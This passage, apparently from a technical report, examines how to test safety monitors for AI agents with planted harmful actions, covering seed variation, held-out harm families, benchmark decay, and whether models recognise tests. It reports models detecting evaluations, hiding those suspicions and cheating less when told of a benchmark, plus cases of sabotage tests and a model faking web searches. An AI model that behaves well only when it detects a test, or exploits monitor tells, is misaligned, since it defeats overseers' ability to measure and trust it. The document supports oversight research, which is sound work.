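### Variations and new kinds of harm

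A safeguard tester could also create seeds quickly by changing old ones. Suppose an old seed has an agent delete a company's customer backups when the user only asked it to free disk space. The tester could change the company, the file names and the wording of the request. These variations would expose a monitor that had memorised the original command, but not one that had learned to recognise deleted backups and little else.

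A monitor can also overfit to the program that generates the seeds. If one language model writes all of them, the phrases and plots it uses most often may become clues, just as the prompts in Fomin's collection contained clues to their source. The tester can check for this by having people or a different language model write some of the seeds for the same kinds of harm and comparing the catch rates.

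Anthropic's tool Bloom shows what a generator can do. It tests AI models for unwanted behaviour, such as sabotage, rather than testing monitors, but a tester could adapt the idea. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain that the user describes a behaviour and a language model invents scenarios that might bring it out. The tool then simulates the user and any software the tested model tries to use, and another model scores the result. Each run produces different scenarios, even from the same settings. (Bloom calls its settings file a "seed", which is a different meaning from the one used here.)

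A large set of generated tests can contain few distinct ideas. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four variations on each. A safeguard tester using similar settings should treat the set as closer to ten independent seeds than to 50.

Changing the generator can also change the scores. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues told a model to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, then had several language models try to bring this out. On a ten-point scale, its average score for the behaviour was only 1 point higher than a normal model's when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about 6 points higher when the other models did. A tester who switched generators between quarters could easily mistake this for a change in the safeguard. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the settings with every result. Bloom can also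 reuse identical prompts in short tests that need exact comparisons.

A tester can check whether a safeguard handles unfamiliar harm by holding out whole families of seeds. A family is a kind of harmful action, such as deleting backups, leaking passwords or installing tampered software. The builders receive no examples from the held-out families, and the tester reports the catch rate for each one separately.

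Releasing a safeguard built without examples from some families could leave customers unprotected. To avoid this, builders can adapt Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out method by making test copies that each leave out one family, then releasing a version built with examples from every family. Testing the copies shows how well the building method handles new kinds of harm, but it doesn't give the released version's exact catch rate.

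*StepShield* (2026) reports a test of this kind on two monitors for AI agents. One was a language model with examples of harmful behaviour in its instructions. When the researchers removed the examples from one family at a time, its score for intervening early fell by only 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other monitor used fixed rules to search for suspicious text, and its score fell by 0.07 on average. For attacks through tampered software, that monitor's score fell from 0.26 to 0.12.

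The language model's small drop is encouraging but doesn't prove that it could handle unfamiliar harm, since its training data probably described all these kinds of attack. The rule-based monitor wasn't trained on examples, so its larger drop reflects gaps in its rules.

Separate scores also keep strong results on some families from hiding a weakness in another. The safeguard in *Owner-Harm* (2026) blocked only 3.7 or 14.8 percent of AgentDojo's 27 attack tasks, depending on its configuration. A comparison on 176 other harmful scenarios suggested that the weakness was specific to harm to the person or company using the agent. *Owner-Harm* also includes a new test with 300 harmful cases, but states that it is not a held-out set, because the safeguard's author wrote the test after tuning the safeguard. Testers could likewise label which of their own seeds are held out.

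New families are harder to find than new variations. *BraveGuard* (2026) collected new risks and attack patterns from published research and used them to improve a guard model for agents that use computers. Testers can search the same publications, but a family they find there may already be in the builders' training data. Incidents that customers report privately are more likely to be new to builders at other companies, though there may be too few to fill a test set.

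### What happens when a test changes slowly

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it about 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, explains the decision. The company examined 138 problems that one of its older models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, and one required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

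OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original solutions or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, enough to add about 6 points to a score on the whole test. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because its models competed on the test, but this evidence counted against one of them. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the test.

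A rule that retired tests only when scores neared 100 percent would not have caught this. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the flawed problems made up about 16 percent of the test, so a model without inside knowledge might never have scored much above 84. Scores on a safeguard test can stall in the same way if some of its seeds are commands that the user had authorised. When a catch rate stops rising, the tester should check the missed seeds for mistakes before blaming the safeguard.

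Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted images for many years. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. British rules require 10 percent of the images in each collection to be replaced every year, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Provision of a Third Party Assessor of Threat Image Projection* (2023). At that rate, replacing every image takes ten years. After each year's changes, an assessor who had no part in making the collection checks it.

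In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. The airport used two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10 percent a year. The screeners' average hit rate rose over four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had grown familiar with the images.

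A rough calculation suggests that familiarity with exact images played a limited part. The average screener had about 345 tests every six months. If these were spread evenly over 2,000 images, a screener would see the same image about once every three years. But each item appeared in four images, taken from different angles, so a screener might have seen the same gun or bomb more than once a year.

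The airport could not restore its screeners to an earlier state, as a tester can with software. It could use new recruits in place of the frozen version, because they have seen neither the old images nor the new ones. If recruits found both sets of images equally hard but experienced screeners did much better on the old set, familiarity would be the likely reason.

The rising hit rate made the test less informative because screeners' scores differed less. A basic level of reliability took 93 tests per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend replacing more images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent, starting with the easiest. Despite the slow replacement, screeners who did better on the inserted images were still more likely to find real prohibited items that people carried through the checkpoint in secret tests.

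### Finding the right interval

No builder of safeguards for AI agents appears to publish a schedule for replacing its seeds. Research on other AI tests does not provide an interval that safeguard testers could adopt, either. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives no estimate of how long AI benchmarks stay useful, because an estimate would require an agreed definition of usefulness and dated records of past scores.

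A tester can look for a suitable replacement interval by grouping seeds by time in use and comparing the current version with the frozen one on each group. If the current version's lead is about the same on new seeds and seeds from the previous quarter, but 10 points larger on seeds that are two quarters old, the tester should replace seeds before their third quarter. If the lead is no larger on older seeds after a year, the tester can replace them less often and spend the money on new families. With 100 seeds in each group, a 10-point difference could still be due to chance, so the tester should combine results from several rotations before settling on an interval. The tester also needs to measure again whenever the builders start receiving more detailed feedback, because the seeds might then need replacing sooner.

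## Can a safeguard tell a planted action from a real one?

Language models can often tell a test from real use, so a monitor built on one may pick out planted actions even when each one is secret and new. Researchers have mostly studied this ability in the models that run agents, and there is much less evidence about monitors. A tester can check for the problem by seeing whether anyone can tell planted harmless actions from real harmless ones.

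### How a seed gives itself away

A tell is a feature that planted actions share and real ones lack. A tester in a hurry may call the company Acme, use addresses at example.com and put the only valuable file in a folder named "secrets". The planted session may be short and tidy, with no typos or abandoned attempts. All the planted actions may arrive within an hour from an account with no history. The harm may also be more blatant than most harm that agents cause by mistake.

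Suppose 120 of 200 newly planted harmful commands mention example.com, and a monitor has learned to block any command that does. It catches all 120, plus 56 of the other 80 (70 percent), so it scores 88 percent overall. Real harmful commands almost never mention example.com, so in use the monitor catches only about 70 percent of them. Replacing the planted commands with new ones won't reveal the overestimate if the new ones mention example.com just as often.

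A monitor can learn to use a tell like this in training if its builders wrote the harmful examples themselves and took the harmless ones from real logs. A monitor built on a general language model may not need such training, because it can infer from the whole scenario that it is a test.

The error can also go the other way. A monitor that detects signs of a test might become stricter, which would raise its catch rate. But it might also allow a command to delete an obviously fake database because the deletion would hurt nobody, and this would lower its catch rate.

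### How well language models recognise tests

In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew attention for telling its testers it thought they were testing it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and usually measure it by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or real use.

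*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. These figures are the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

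Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The transcripts and questions differed from those used in 2025, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much models have improved.

They also had six models rate how much real conversations looked like tests, using conversations in which the same six models had written the replies. All six gave the lowest ratings to the conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, mostly because of differences in style. If one language model writes the seeds and another produces the real actions, a monitor could learn to tell the two models apart.

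Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found an even sharper division. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own conversations and test runs and classify each as real use or a test:

| Source of the transcripts | Share classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% |
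| Tests for scheming | 99.99% |
| SWE-bench, a public coding test | 100% |
| A private coding test | 99.51% |
| A private question-answering test | 98.89% |

The model identified the private tests almost as reliably as the public one, so it can't have depended on having memorised the questions. The reasons it gave were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people who were informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

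To make the simulated conversations, the researchers took real ones, cut them off after a user's message, and had the model write the next reply. Nearly all of each transcript was therefore real, which probably explains why the model rarely identified it as a test.

Models don't always mention their suspicions. GPT-5.2 classified 99.99 percent of the scheming transcripts as tests when asked, but it had reasoned explicitly about being tested in only 26.8 percent of those runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by Apollo Research, the newer GPT-6 Astra voiced such suspicions in 41.1 percent of runs, and in 50.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed to be substantial evidence about the model either way.

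OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Recognising a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such thoughts led to less. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model.

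A small experiment suggests that newer models may react more strongly to being told of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line announcing a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The results come from one task, and peralice called them very tentative.

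### What this means for monitors

All these experiments concern the model being tested. A monitor judges someone else's action and may never consider whether that action is part of a test. The results from Williams and colleagues come closest to a monitor's situation, since a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the finished transcripts. They show that a language model reading an agent's work could recognise many tests if asked, but not that a monitor does so unasked, or that it would block more commands if it did.

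Some monitors also have fewer clues about whether an action was planted. Claude Code's monitor, for example, doesn't read the agent's explanations, so it can't detect whether the agent has said it suspects a test.

A tester could adapt peralice's experiment by running the same seeds twice, once with a line telling the monitor that this is a test. If the catch rate rises, say from 80 to 92 percent, the monitor's verdicts depend on whether it classifies the harm as real, and any sign that the seeds were planted could inflate its score. If the rate doesn't change, that is some reassurance, although the monitor might respond differently when it infers from the seeds themselves that it is being tested.

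Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning can also rescore the monitor after excluding the seeds that its reasoning described as tests. OpenAI did something similar when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in simulated coding work. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags overall, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's output mentioned a suspicion of being tested. This correction misses cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it, which may be more common.

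### Checking for tells with harmless actions

The simplest check would be to mix seeds with real actions and see whether someone can pick out the seeds. But the seeds are harmful and nearly all real actions are harmless, so a good judge could separate them by harm alone. The tester can remove that difference by comparing harmless actions of both kinds:

1. Collect real harmless actions from the logs, with the surrounding session.
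2. Have the people or programs that write the seeds produce planted harmless actions for the same kinds of task.
3. Put each planted action beside a real one, in random order.
4. Ask people and language models which is planted, including the model that the monitor uses.
5. Train a classifier on some of the pairs and score it on the rest.

Accuracy near 50 percent means these judges found little to distinguish the planted actions from the real ones. If accuracy is higher, the tester can identify the cues the judges used, remove them from the seeds, and repeat the check with new pairs.

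*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. The team was testing whether AI models would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, a program in which one language model plays the users and invents the tools' output. Petri's basic version sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake output or unrealistic users, so the team built a closer imitation of Claude Code.

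To check how realistic the imitation was, the researchers summarised tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran those tasks through it. They then showed models a real session and an imitated one and asked which was the test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time.

A judge that is right only 35 percent of the time has found a difference between planted and real actions but has the labels reversed. A monitor could use the same difference, so the tester should worry about any accuracy far from 50 percent, in either direction.

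Even 62 percent can hide a serious problem. Suppose a share *t* of the planted actions have an obvious tell and the rest have none. The judge gets the first group right and guesses on the others, so

accuracy = *t* + (1 − *t*)/2, which gives *t* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

An accuracy of 62 percent would then mean that 24 percent of the planted actions had a tell the judge noticed. With 100 pairs, a judge who guesses will typically score between 40 and 60 percent, so the check could miss a tell that appears in a tenth of the planted actions. With 1,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 47 to 53 percent.

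Williams and colleagues used a similar comparison to improve their simulation of coding agents. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. That rate rose to 49.5 percent after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the project's code from that date, examples of past tool output and read-only access to network services.

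That result may slightly overstate the simulator's realism, because the researchers had revised it over eight rounds to fool this judge, though they also strengthened the judge. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge simulated work by GPT-6 Astra, and the simulated version passed as real 42.6 percent of the time. A tester who improves seeds this way should use one judge only for the final check.

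A larger gap in the check is that harmful seeds can show signs of being planted that harmless ones lack. An unguarded password file may look like bait even if the rest of the session is realistic. In the study by Souly and colleagues, every model judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real sessions, although the same imitation had been hard to spot on ordinary tasks. This may be partly unavoidable, since the models had reason to suspect a test when given unusually sensitive work.

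A test that looks realistic can still give an inaccurate score. The ChatGPT simulation by Williams and colleagues looked about as natural to GPT-5.2 as real conversations did. But when they used the method to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of the model misusing its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

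### More realistic seeds

Basing planted actions on real incidents helps make the harm less blatant and the plots less tidy, but the simulated environment can still contain mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute based a test of GPT-6 Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. According to OpenAI, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this had affected Astra's actions.

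A tester can avoid inventing the context by inserting a harmful command into a real session, as Apollo did for Claude Code's monitor. The agent that produced the rest of the session should also write the command, because a change of author may reveal that the command was planted. The command also has to fit the session's files and permissions, or the monitor may detect that it makes no sense there.

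Seeds should also be rare. Dr Solomon's scanner changed its behaviour after finding eleven infections, and a monitor that reads a whole session could likewise become more likely to flag actions after several harmful commands. A session with one seed among hundreds of ordinary actions is closer to real use.

### Unannounced tests of the version in use

If the vendor doesn't know when a test will take place, its staff can't switch to stricter settings for the day. The tester can send planted actions through an ordinary customer account, at ordinary hours, mixed with that customer's normal work. AMTSO's notice rules allow this, since they let testers announce a range of dates. But hiding the date doesn't remove signs of a test from the planted actions themselves, so a language model may still work out that it is being tested.

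Unannounced tests on a live system need precautions. The tester has to intercept each planted command after the monitor's verdict, so that a command the monitor misses does no damage. The monitor must not be able to detect the interception. At least one person on the customer's security team should know about the test, because staff could otherwise spend hours investigating a theft that never happened.

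The tester also has to use the version that customers get, and the laboratories found they had not been doing this with Qihoo. Small differences in configuration can matter even when nobody intends to deceive. The biosecurity group SecureBio describes testing several variants of the same OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with its separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

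A catch rate therefore applies only to one combination of model, instructions and settings, and the tester should record all three. If a monitor runs on its maker's servers, the maker can change any of them without notice. Retesting after each change would keep the catch rate current, but each run may expose the seeds.

### Comparing planted cases with real ones

The most direct evidence that planted actions are unrealistic is that a safeguard catches them at a different rate from naturally occurring harm of the same kind. Anthropic's monitor missed a larger share of real dangerous actions than of artificial data thefts, but those were different kinds of harm. A fairer comparison would use planted and real deletions that were about equally ambiguous. If the monitor caught 95 percent of the planted deletions and 80 percent of the real ones, the tester would have good reason to look for details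 that distinguish the planted deletions from real ones.

Serious real cases are hard to collect because they are rare. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063 percent. At that rate, a tester would need about 160,000 tasks to find 100 flagged actions. Every flag at OpenAI's highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, has been either a false alarm or a synthetic test, so there are no real cases to compare with the planted ones.

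Flagged actions also leave out the harmful actions that the monitor missed. To find those, people have to review a random sample of the actions it allowed and include any harmful ones that users reported later. If one allowed action in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find ten. They can reduce the work by sampling more of the risky types, such as deletions and uploads, and then weighting the results to match ordinary use.
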